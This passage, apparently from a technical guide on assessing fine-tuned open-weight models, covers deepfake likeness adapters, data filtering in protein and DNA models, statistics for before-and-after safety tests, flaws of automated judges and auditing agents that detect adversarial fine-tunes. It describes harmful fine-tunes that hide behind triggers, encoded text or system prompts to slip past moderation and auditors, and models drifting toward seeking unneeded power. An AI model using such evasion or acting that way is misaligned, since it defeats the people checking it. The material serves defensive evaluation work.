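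Download counts measure popularity, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 is popular mainly because it is a good general model. User requests have a similar weakness because they show which models people want to run at home, but not why. The account that publishes the most compressed copies runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, but its other uploads may reveal more. About 80% of its output was uncensored models, compared with 6% for another large redistributor, which suggests that the second account was converting almost everything it came across.

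10a Labs concluded that applications reveal much more about use than models do. This is reasonable because an application has a user interface, instructions and a stated function. But the finding is little help before a release, when no applications exist yet. The harmful-response rate does not help much either, since a high rate only confirms what the maker has already announced. It is more useful to find out what the model can do for a criminal that other available models cannot, which requires worst-case testing.

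### Adapters that reproduce a person's likeness

An image generator's original training lets it draw the faces of very famous people. To make it draw anyone else reliably, a user can train an adapter on photographs of that person. Guides on Civitai recommend 20 to 30 pictures, and one video tutorial claims the training takes 15 minutes on a single powerful graphics card.

Such adapters have legitimate uses. People make them of themselves, and an actor might agree to one for a film. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the models people had published by the end of 2024. Nearly all the models that makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai were built to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. There were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

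The team also labelled more than 15,000 widely downloaded models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using each model's name and description. All were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image generators. Just over 2,000 were built to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted a woman. Flux was released in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

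Most of the people depicted were actresses, musicians and other public figures, but some were hardly known to the public. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models carried an Instagram tag, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

These figures don't show how many people made sexual images, or any images, because users run the adapters on their own computers. The two samples overlap, and the same adapter may appear on both hubs. The study also leaves out privately shared adapters, which probably include many of the worst.

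### What the adapter file cannot reveal

Testing an adapter's weights cannot show whether the person it depicts consented. If a studio with an actress's consent and a stalker without it train adapters on the same 20 photographs of her with the same settings, they can produce identical files.

Sexual use is hidden for a different reason. The adapter needs to contain only the person's appearance, because the nudity can come from elsewhere. As explained earlier, an adapter adds a correction BA to a table of weights W. Users can load two adapters at once, and the image generator then computes with

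W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where the first correction supplies the face and the second, trained on pornography, supplies the rest. The maker of the first adapter may have used only red-carpet photographs. An assessor who tests it with the ordinary starting model may see nothing but portraits, and testing it with a pornographic adapter would mean producing the very images that the assessment is supposed to prevent. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images at all for this reason.

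That leaves the listing. The table shows how often certain tags appeared on the 34,439 "Celebrity" models.

| Tag | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "female" | 6,883 | 20.0% |
| "sexy" | 4,998 | 14.5% |
| "Instagram" or "Insta" | 1,165 | 3.4% |
| "male" | 99 | 0.3% |
| "nude" | 77 | 0.2% |
| "nsfw" (not safe for work) | 46 | 0.1% |

An explicit tag is strong evidence of sexual intent, but the lack of one is weak evidence either way, because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people and makers have good reason to avoid words that would attract attention. Model names are unreliable for the same reason. In the hand-labelled sample, only about 260 of the models depicting real people had names that indicated sexual content, usually because the person was an adult performer or the title included a hint such as "(18+)".

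Descriptions are occasionally frank. One maker explained that the training pictures were explicit and that the results would be "mostly bias on NSFW". Others asked users not to make sexual images, but did nothing to prevent it. Example pictures reveal little because Civitai requires them to be clean for the model to stay up. Hawkins and colleagues found more clues in the uploaders' account names, some of which included words like "hotties".

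Low download numbers don't show that this type of model is safe. An adapter of a schoolgirl can do her great harm even if only one classmate downloads it. Models of real people made up 35% of the Flux models studied on Civitai but only 21% of the downloads, presumably because each one interests a limited audience.

The most useful sign to look for is a mention of consent. Hawkins and colleagues found none in any of the model descriptions they examined. Some of the people depicted may have agreed, but an uploader who has permission has little reason to hide it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs should ask for evidence of consent before hosting an adapter of a real person. An assessor can apply the same rule before release and treat an adapter without such evidence as a likely problem, even if the rest of the listing looks innocent. The "tool" argument also fails here because everything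 an adapter of a real person produces affects the person it depicts, while an uncensored chatbot has many uses that affect nobody else.

### Biological models with missing data

Biological design models learn from DNA or proteins much as chatbots learn from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Developers train a protein model by hiding some of the amino acids in millions of known proteins and having it fill them in. The trained model can help predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation, which is useful in medicine. Safety researchers worry that some of these models could also help someone design a new pathogen.

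A model of this kind doesn't hold conversations, so developers can't train it to refuse. Some remove data from the training set instead. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, when they trained this large open-weight model of DNA. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of their protein model's training data. Unlike refusal training, this should prevent the model from learning the ability at all.

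Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested whether filtering works and whether its effect lasts. The researchers, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much each affects a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

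Leaving out the viral data worked fairly well and had a larger effect in larger models. Between the smallest and the largest model, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 without viral proteins. The score for all other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way.

When the team fine-tuned the models on the data it had left out, nearly all of the missing ability came back. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of rented computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate, from another team's work, that undoing a similar exclusion in a chatbot-sized text model would cost less than $100.

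Fine-tuning on permitted data also restored part of the ability. After the team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, although the same training also improved the unfiltered model. A laboratory that fine-tunes a filtered model for harmless work can therefore partly undo the filtering without meaning to, much as ordinary training data can weaken a chatbot's refusals.

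The evidence on Evo 2 itself is similar but less complete. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Black and others, in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of the abilities of concern. Nobody has trained Evo 2 on all the data for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the missing ability fine-tuning restored.

None of these results measures danger directly. Predicting the effect of a mutation is far from making a pathogen, and no accepted method converts a test score into a level of risk. The 2026 study used a single family of models that was never especially good with viral proteins, and its cost estimate excludes data collection. Maiwald and colleagues considered that a fair simplification for proteins because most of the relevant data are public.

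### Signs of purpose in biological models

An assessor can learn more from a biological model's training data than from its name or description. If someone fine-tunes a model on data its developer deliberately left out, the assessor should assume, until tests show otherwise, that the model now has the ability it lacked. But vaccine researchers have good reasons to train on such data, so although the data indicate what the model can probably do, they don't show what the person who fine-tuned it intends.

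Missing training data are just as ambiguous. *GENERator* (2025) describes a DNA model trained without any viral genomes, but its developers left them out to keep the subject matter coherent, not for safety. They call adding viral sequences in later training a promising direction. An assessor who treated the omission as a safeguard would misunderstand why it was made and probably how long it will last.

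Tests on the model itself are more reliable for a biological model than for a likeness adapter, because the ability in question is in the weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how to run such tests, with Evo 2 as the main example. The assessor tests the model before and after fine-tuning on viral data, and examines both its output and its internal activity. Checking the internal activity matters because a model may hold useful information that its normal output doesn't show, and a small extra program can sometimes extract it.

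Downloads and user requests are weaker signs of misuse for these models. The studies above did not survey what people publish or ask for, so nobody knows how well either measure would predict misuse. A low download count would not be very reassuring anyway, since the concern is a few skilled people rather than a large audience.

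## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

The easiest way to find out whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe is to run the same prompts through the starting model and the fine-tuned model and compare their harmful-response rates. A developer who tests only the fine-tuned model and gets harmful answers to 7% of the prompts can't tell whether the model inherited all of that from the starting model or the training caused most of it. In the first case the developer needs a different starting model, and in the second case different data or training settings.

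The comparison can detect weakened refusals and other changes in a model's answers, but a small change is hard to tell from chance.

### The difference and its margin of error

Let p₀ be the harmful-response rate before fine-tuning, p₁ the rate after it, and n the number of prompts. The difference and its standard error are

d = p₁ − p₀

SE = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ]

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies such formulas by treating the prompts in a test as a random sample of all the prompts its authors might have written. The standard error (SE) is then roughly how much d would typically vary between such samples. At the usual 5% level, a difference is statistically significant when z = d/SE is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

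Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 13 of the 330 HEx-PHI prompts before fine-tuning and to 23 after it. The rate rises from 3.9% to 7.0%, but the increase is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The standard error of the change is 1.8 percentage points, so z is about 1.7, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 6.5.

This calculation treats the two results as if they came from unrelated sets of prompts, which wastes information. Both models answered the same prompts, so the tester can compare them one prompt at a time. Let b be the number of prompts that became harmful after fine-tuning and c the number that stopped being harmful. The paired standard error is approximately

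SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

The totals of 13 and 23 fit several different patterns, and they lead to different conclusions.

| Of the 13 prompts with harmful answers before | Newly harmful (b) | No longer harmful (c) | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 still get one | 10 | 0 | 0.9 points | 3.2 |
| 8 still get one | 15 | 5 | 1.3 points | 2.3 |
| None still gets one | 23 | 13 | 1.8 points | 1.7 |

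In the first two cases the rise passes the 5% standard. Pairing helps because some prompts are harder to refuse than others, whichever model receives them, and this variation cancels when the tester compares the two models' answers to the same prompt. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two models' scores, divided by the number of prompts. A fine-tuned model is a modified copy of its starting model, so the two will usually fail on many of the same prompts. The tester has to keep each model's result for every prompt, because the two totals alone don't allow a paired test.

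### What a clean result leaves open

If the fine-tuned model gives no harmful answers to 330 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.9%. At that rate p, the chance of 330 clean answers, (1 − p)³³⁰, is about 5%. A chatbot that received 10,000 such requests could therefore answer about 90 of them harmfully.

A comparison that finds no difference should also state how large a difference it could have missed. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. In the HEx-PHI example, that is 4.9 points without pairing and 3.8 points in the middle case of the table. Detecting a rise of 3 points in that middle case would take about 520 prompts. Tests with few prompts can miss much larger changes. In Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the smallest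 change that a set of 35 harmful requests could detect was 11 to 23 points.

Asking each question several times also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but lowering it much further requires more questions. Rewording the same question adds less information than it appears to, because a model that answers one version harmfully tends to answer the others harmfully too. In Kaplan's data, with six wordings of each question, this correlation multiplied the variance by up to three. Thousands of answers to the eight open questions in the original work on emergent misalignment give a precise result for those questions, but the sample size is still only eight when drawing conclusions about questions in general.

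Some testers try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Miller advises against this unless users will also run the model at zero, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in five may never give one at temperature zero.

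### How far the scores move

The formulas above account for chance in the prompts and answers, but not in training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measures how much chance in training matters. The researchers, from the National Research Council Canada, did the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The researchers trained adapters for two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two datasets, Dolly and part of Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. Each run made five passes over the data (epochs), and the researchers saved the model after every pass. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. With a further experiment described below, this produced 150 saved models, or checkpoints.

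The team tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 categories from threats to unqualified medical advice. The score is the share of requests that a model fulfils, as judged by a language model trained on human ratings. They ran the tests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

Every combination of model and dataset became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning. The size of the increase was much less stable:

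- **Repeated tests.** The team tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7. The scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for starting models, and enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusion.
- **Random seed.** In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Chance in the answers alone would typically spread five scores at that level by less than 5 points.
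- **Temperature.** The Llama models averaged higher at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.
- **Number of passes.** Scores kept rising with further passes or stayed at the raised level. Earlier studies had disagreed on this, and one had found a small fall.

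In the further experiment, the team trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. It was far less harmful than when trained on the original answers, and after one pass on Dolly it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The training procedure alone therefore does not cause most of the damage, which depends on what the new answers contain.

GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies, and Fraser and colleagues suspect there were other safeguards they could not observe. The model's scores also varied widely between seeds.

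The study used one English benchmark and mostly small models, so the 9-point spread can't be used as an estimate for a large one. Fraser and colleagues describe the starting models as instruction-tuned, but the download pages they cite are for the versions without instruction tuning. It is therefore unclear how much safety training these models had before fine-tuning.

### Why a single pass or fail misleads

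Suppose a developer releases a model if its harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI is below 5%, which allows at most 16 harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 6% will pass about 22% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 4% will fail about 17% of the time. If the developer retrains with new seeds until one version passes, the chance of approving a model with a true rate above the limit rises.

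A stricter rule is to treat the model as unsafe until the test shows otherwise. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the model may give no more than 9 harmful answers in 330. This rule rarely passes an unsafe model, but it would also fail a model with a true rate of 4% about 85% of the time. The remedy is a larger test. Without one, a developer has to choose between approving unsafe models and rejecting safe ones.

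Variation between seeds matters most for claims about a dataset or a training method, such as a claim that it preserves safety. People who download a model get one particular file, so the developer has to test that file. If the developer later retrains the model on the same data with the same settings, they have to test the new file too.

### Errors by automated judges

The language models that usually score the answers make mistakes. Let t be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the true harmful-response rate is R, the judge will report on average

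M = f + (t − f)R

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, caught 97% of the harmful answers, but the published figures imply it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose chatbot, caught only 17% of the harmful answers and flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. The table applies the formula to a model whose true rate rises from 4% to 7%.

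| Judge | Reported before | Reported after | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 19.2% | 21.7% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.5 points |

Neither judge comes close to the true rates. The first still reports most of the rise, because its false alarms are the same before and after fine-tuning and cancel out in the difference. Harm that a judge misses does shrink the difference, as the second row shows. Kaplan argues from the cancellation that a before-and-after comparison doesn't need a perfect judge, which is right about false alarms but not about missed harm.

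The argument also depends on the judge making the same errors with both models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges checked on one model's answers can be less accurate on another's. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, such as making it terser or friendlier, so a judge could rate the two versions differently even if they are equally safe.

Judges can also fail by not giving a score. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, a safety filter blocked one judge from rating many of the answers that broke the rules. If a tester drops unrated answers, the tested model looks safer than it is. Several other judges in that study missed violations more often than they raised false alarms.

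In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) correct for the judge's known errors. People label a small set of answers, the tester uses those labels to estimate t and f, and the formula converts the acceptable harmful-response rate into the rate this judge would report. They then make the limit stricter to allow for errors in the estimates. They found that this uncertainty considerably weakens the test, and that when the judge is poor enough, the human labels alone work better. The problem is worse when harm is rare, because 100 random answers from a model with a 4% harmful-response rate will include only about four harmful ones, too few to estimate t.

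A small team can avoid much of this by reading the answers themselves. If both models answer each HEx-PHI prompt once, there are 660 answers, which take one person about 11 hours to read at a minute each. The reader shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

### Failing to refuse and giving competent help

A model that doesn't refuse may still give no useful help. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a user asked for insults to use against a mother-in-law over her politics. The tuned Llama model replied with a mild remark about the economy, while the tuned Mistral model gave a list of abuse. SORRY-Bench counted both as fulfilled requests. Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, scored them 0.04 and 0.90.

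A model that rarely complies with harmful requests can still give severely harmful answers when it does. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini refused most of the hate-speech requests, but the version trained on Dolly produced a threat to kill someone for voting. Fraser and colleagues did not see this behaviour in the original model. A report should therefore measure both how often the model complies and how harmful its answers are when it does.

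For abuse, a toxicity score is a reasonable second measure. StrongREJECT, which scores usable detail, covers a wider range of requests. Neither shows whether malicious code would run or instructions would work. Checking this requires an expert or a practical test, and it matters most for the worst kinds of misuse.

### The model's own subject, languages and settings

General prompt sets contain little about any one trade. Testing an insurance chatbot requires prompts about faking a claim, hiding an illness from an insurer or pressuring an elderly customer, written the way its users write. Prompts based on the training data can reveal even more, but they belong in a fuller audit.

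Automated judges are weakest on this kind of material. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate the same answers in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and crime but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it, while the other judges were more lenient. An insurance chatbot could pass or fail depending on the judge. Ratings also changed when the team translated or reworded an answer. The study had no correct labels, so it measured consistency, not accuracy, though an inconsistent judge can't always be right. A developer whose chatbot serves customers in Arabic needs to test it with Arabic prompts and have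 an Arabic speaker check the judge's ratings.

Average scores can hide a change in one area. In a preliminary test by Kaplan, harmful training did not detectably change a model's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour, but its score for declining unneeded power and resources fell by about 18 points. Results by category are therefore worth reporting, but some apparent changes may be due to chance. Even if the model has not changed, testing each of HEx-PHI's 11 categories separately at the 5% significance level will produce at least one false alarm about 43% of the time.

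Users of a reasoning model can often shorten its written reasoning or switch it off. Kaplan fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions, three-quarters of which had subtly harmful answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. The finding comes from one fairly small model, but the gap is large enough that a developer should test both settings if users can choose between them.

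Kaplan also trained a version on correct medical advice only. With reasoning off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the untuned model's. This was an exploratory result from 35 prompts, but it shows why a control is useful. If a developer suspects that part of a dataset is harmful, comparing the tuned model with the starting model mixes the effect of that part with the effect of fine-tuning in general. The developer can separate the two effects by comparing the tuned model with a second model trained on the same amount of data without the suspect part. The comparison with the starting model still matters for a release decision, because users are exposed to both effects.

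### Image models and SPQR

SPQR, a benchmark first published in November 2025, applies the same comparison to image generators. Alam and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had altered to stop them producing nudity, violence and similar content, fine-tuned them on harmless pictures, and tested them again with harmful prompts. The name stands for the four things it scores: safety before fine-tuning, prompt adherence (how well the picture matches the request), quality, and robustness (how well the safety lasts).

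The team fine-tuned the models by training an adapter, only the layers that connect text to image, or all the weights of the main image network. The data were ordinary captioned photographs, similar photographs with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi, and artistic or medical images. Two automated classifiers labelled the pictures safe or unsafe. On 250 images that people had also labelled, they wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones.

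If h is a model's harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, robustness is

R = 1 / (1 + exp(h_after − h_before))

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four parts, so one very low part lowers it sharply. For robustness, a model whose harmfulness doesn't change scores 0.5, not 1, and a change of a few points moves the robustness score almost to 0 or 1. The last column below applies the robustness formula in reverse to the published scores for full fine-tuning on ordinary photographs.

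| Safety method | Robustness | Implied change in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.149 | +1.7 points |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | +1.7 points |
| STEREO | 0.383 | +0.5 points |
| ESD | 0.684 | −0.8 points |
| RECE | 0.980 | −3.9 points |

By Alam and colleagues' own formula, these averages changed by only a few points, and models with the last two methods became safer, although the paper describes a general collapse of safety. The changes were larger under harder conditions. ESD's robustness fell from 0.684 to 0.227 when the captions were in Arabic. It fell to 0.020 when the team tuned the model on ordinary photographs and tested it with prompts written to get round safety measures, which implies a rise of about 3.9 points. Adapters did less damage than full fine-tuning for most methods, but not for AdvUnlearn.

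The benchmark's most useful finding for developers is that image quality improved after fine-tuning with each of the 11 safety methods, and the match between picture and prompt improved or stayed the same. A developer who checked only whether the pictures had improved would have concluded that fine-tuning succeeded every time, even when the model had become less safe. For a release decision, the harmfulness scores before and after fine-tuning are easier to interpret than R.

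### A minimum protocol for a small team

The steps below combine recommendations by Miller, Fraser and colleagues, and Kaplan. The numbers are a reasonable minimum for a team that can run a few thousand prompts, though no standard specifies them.

1. **Decide in advance.** Before testing, write down the prompts, the judge, the highest acceptable harmful-response rate and the largest acceptable rise.
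2. **Choose the prompts.** Use a public set of at least 300 harmful requests and write at least 100 more about the model's own subject, in every language it will serve. Add 100 harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
3. **Keep conditions equal.** Run both models on the same server with the same system prompt. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running an unchanged model.
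4. **Sample as users will.** Ask each prompt five times at the temperature users will have, and test with reasoning both on and off if they can choose.
5. **Include controls.** Test the starting model twice. The difference between its two results should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the set-up. If part of the data is suspect, also train and test a model without that part.
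6. **Repeat the training.** Train with at least three seeds, and five if possible. This can be affordable, as each of Fraser and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini runs cost between $17 and $38. Choose which version to release before looking at the safety scores, or test the chosen version again with new prompts.
7. **Check the judge.** Read every answer that the judge flagged or refused to score, and at least 200 of the others. If none of those 200 is harmful, the judge may still be missing harm in up to about 1.5% of the answers it passed.
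8. **Analyse by prompt.** Average the five answers to each prompt, take the difference between the models, and calculate the standard error from those differences. Treat rewordings of one prompt as a single group. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations.
9. **Report the uncertainty.** Give both rates, the difference with its 95% interval, the smallest change the test could detect, and the results by category and by seed. State the temperature, system prompt, reasoning setting, number of passes and judge. If the test finds no harmful answers or no change, give the largest rate or change that the data still allow.

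## Auditing the data and the trained model together

A content filter checks training examples one at a time, so it misses harm that comes from training on many examples together, as in subliminal learning or when fine-tuning on everyday instructions weakens a chatbot's refusals. Someone who wants to hide a harmful purpose can also spread it over many examples that each look harmless.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the training data of eight deliberately harmful fine-tunes. The tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets. Two of them included examples from HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, and the tool flagged about 11% of HelpSteer, including a passage about people's fear of death. In one of those two datasets, 1% of the examples were meant to cause harm, and the tool flagged none of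 these.

An assessor can do better by examining the data and the trained model together. The assessor can question the model about anything that looks suspicious in the data, and use its answers to judge whether the suspicion was justified.

### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is an AI system that inspects a fine-tuned model and its training data and gives the job a risk score. Egler and colleagues built theirs from Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, using written instructions and no extra training. The agent receives the training data and access to both the starting model and the tuned model. It has six tools, which it can use in any order and as often as it likes:

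- read a single training example
- request a summary of the whole dataset, which a smaller model writes from batches of 100 examples
- send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers
- run the HEx-PHI benchmark on either model
- run HEx-PHI in an altered form, for example with a system prompt copied from the training data
- write and run Python code

The altered benchmark is included because several of the harmful models looked fairly safe on the ordinary one and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data. In a typical successful audit, the agent reads a few examples, notices a recurring phrase or system prompt, adds it to a harmful request and sends the modified request to both models. If only the tuned model complies, the training probably caused the change. The agent then writes a report and gives a score from 0 (no risk) to 10.

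When the agent could only read the data and query the models, an audit took several minutes and cost about $1. The fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Audits with more tools took longer and cost more.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models that they had tuned through OpenAI's service. Of the eight harmful models, two became compliant under a particular system prompt, two used encoded text, and two were trained on the insecure-code data described earlier, one of them with a trigger. Another was trained on number lists written by a misaligned model, and the last on the data with 1% harmful examples. The five benign models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, instructions in Kashmiri, and the insecure code requested for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100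 of benign ones per set.

### Detection rates

Whoever uses the agent has to choose a threshold score at which a job counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs in which the agent detected the harm, at a given false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of audits of harmless jobs that the agent wrongly flagged.

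| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Querying both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, queries and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, queries and altered benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same with dataset summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
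| The same with summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent's detection rate was 19.4% with the standard benchmark alone, 23.1% with the training data alone and 56.2% with the full set of tools. It detected each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect, and when the agent did flag it, it often gave the wrong reason, mistaking the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to switch off the model's refusals.

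These percentages are less precise than they look. The false positive rate comes from 100 audits of five benign models, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. Even if the audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.4%, and repeated audits of the same five models are not independent.

The last row of the table depends heavily on that one audit. With a threshold of 9, the agent wrongly flagged one benign audit and caught 56.2% of the harmful ones. A threshold strict enough to remove the false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. Python makes almost no difference at the 5% level, although it seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at the 1% level. The 5% results are steadier, and in them the standard benchmark with data and queries does about as well as the full set of tools.

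Combining several audits helps more reliably. Egler and colleagues had the agent audit each fine-tuning job ten times and gave the ten reports to another copy of the agent, which investigated further and set the final score. When the agent could only inspect the data and query the model, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. At about $1 per audit, it would cost a little over $10 a job, still less than a tenth of the average price of the fine-tuning.

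Claude Sonnet 4 was released in 2025, so a newer model may detect more. But Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still often evade the agent, and they expect people to develop new attacks against it.

### Benign jobs with real faults

The agent often gave high scores to benign models, sometimes with good reason. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. The model trained on insecure code for teaching could supply working exploits. Training on Alpaca can weaken a model's refusals, as earlier experiments showed. The protein model's high scores were less justified, because the agent mistook the model's answers for false medical information.

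Part of the difficulty is that Egler and colleagues labelled these five jobs benign because nobody had designed them to do harm, whereas the agent scored the trained model. If harmless data had weakened the model's refusals, they counted a flag as an error, although a developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know about it. The study therefore gives no detection rate for accidental loss of safety, and the researchers say such cases remain hard to classify. Better tools may make the problem worse, since a skilled tester can get an ordinary model to misbehave.

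The agent's written evidence is therefore more useful than its score for a release decision. A developer can repeat the prompts that led to the flag on both models, count how often each one gives harmful help, and judge whether real users would ever write anything similar.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when few jobs are harmful. Let π be the share of jobs that are harmful, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

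πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a fine-tuning service runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. With a detection rate of 56.2%, the agent catches about 6 of the 10. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. Only about one flag in nineteen is correct, and about four harmful jobs are missed.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, more than a third of the flags would be correct. If instead the actual false positive rate were 5%, which the data do not rule out, only about one flag in ninety would be correct.

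A service that automatically blocked every flagged job would turn away about 100 legitimate customers to stop 6 harmful ones. Having a person review each flagged job works better. About 1 in 19 flagged jobs is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all jobs, and reviewing 106 flagged jobs at half an hour each would take about 53 hours.

Repeating the audit removes only the errors that vary between runs. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a different method, which looks for signs of tampering in a model's answers on particular tasks. In three runs on 48 clean fine-tuned models, it flagged one, two and one of them, including the same model each time. That model had learned to write sentences from tables of data, and it used the word "record" in nearly all of its answers, while the starting model never did. The method could not distinguish this harmless habit from planted content because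 it had no information about which tasks the model had learned. Anyone with the training data could have cleared that model quickly.

### Persona vectors

Auditing agents of this kind work only from the text a model produces. Other methods examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. Activations can change in ways that don't show in the model's ordinary answers.

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen and others introduced the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises it. The only input that a person has to write is a description of the trait. The model then answers questions in two ways, once showing the trait and once not, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

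v = mean(with the trait) − mean(without the trait)

To screen a training example, the assessor compares its answer, y, with the answer y′ that the starting model would have given to the same message, x. With a(x, y) for the average activations while the model processes an answer, and v̂ for the vector scaled to length 1, the example's score is

[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v̂

Training on an example with a high score would push the model towards the trait. The average score over a dataset forecasts how training on it will change the model, and the individual scores show which examples to remove. According to the textbook, this catches examples that content filters miss. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) say in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that Chen and others found strong correlations between such scores and how models changed after training.

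The weakness is that someone has to name the trait beforehand, so a developer who screens only for flattery and dishonesty will miss a problem that nobody thought of.

### Finding a problem that nobody named

Xiao and Aranguri tried to remove that limitation. They studied OLMo 2, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions. In the training stage they examined, the model learns from 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

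The researchers took real users' prompts and recorded how the model's answers changed during this stage, as a difference in activations. They also recorded the difference in activations between the better and worse answers in a sample of the training pairs. They then calculated how closely each change in behaviour matched each pair, and grouped those changes with similar patterns of matches. Some groups were trivial, such as a new habit of putting titles in bold. In another group, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse.

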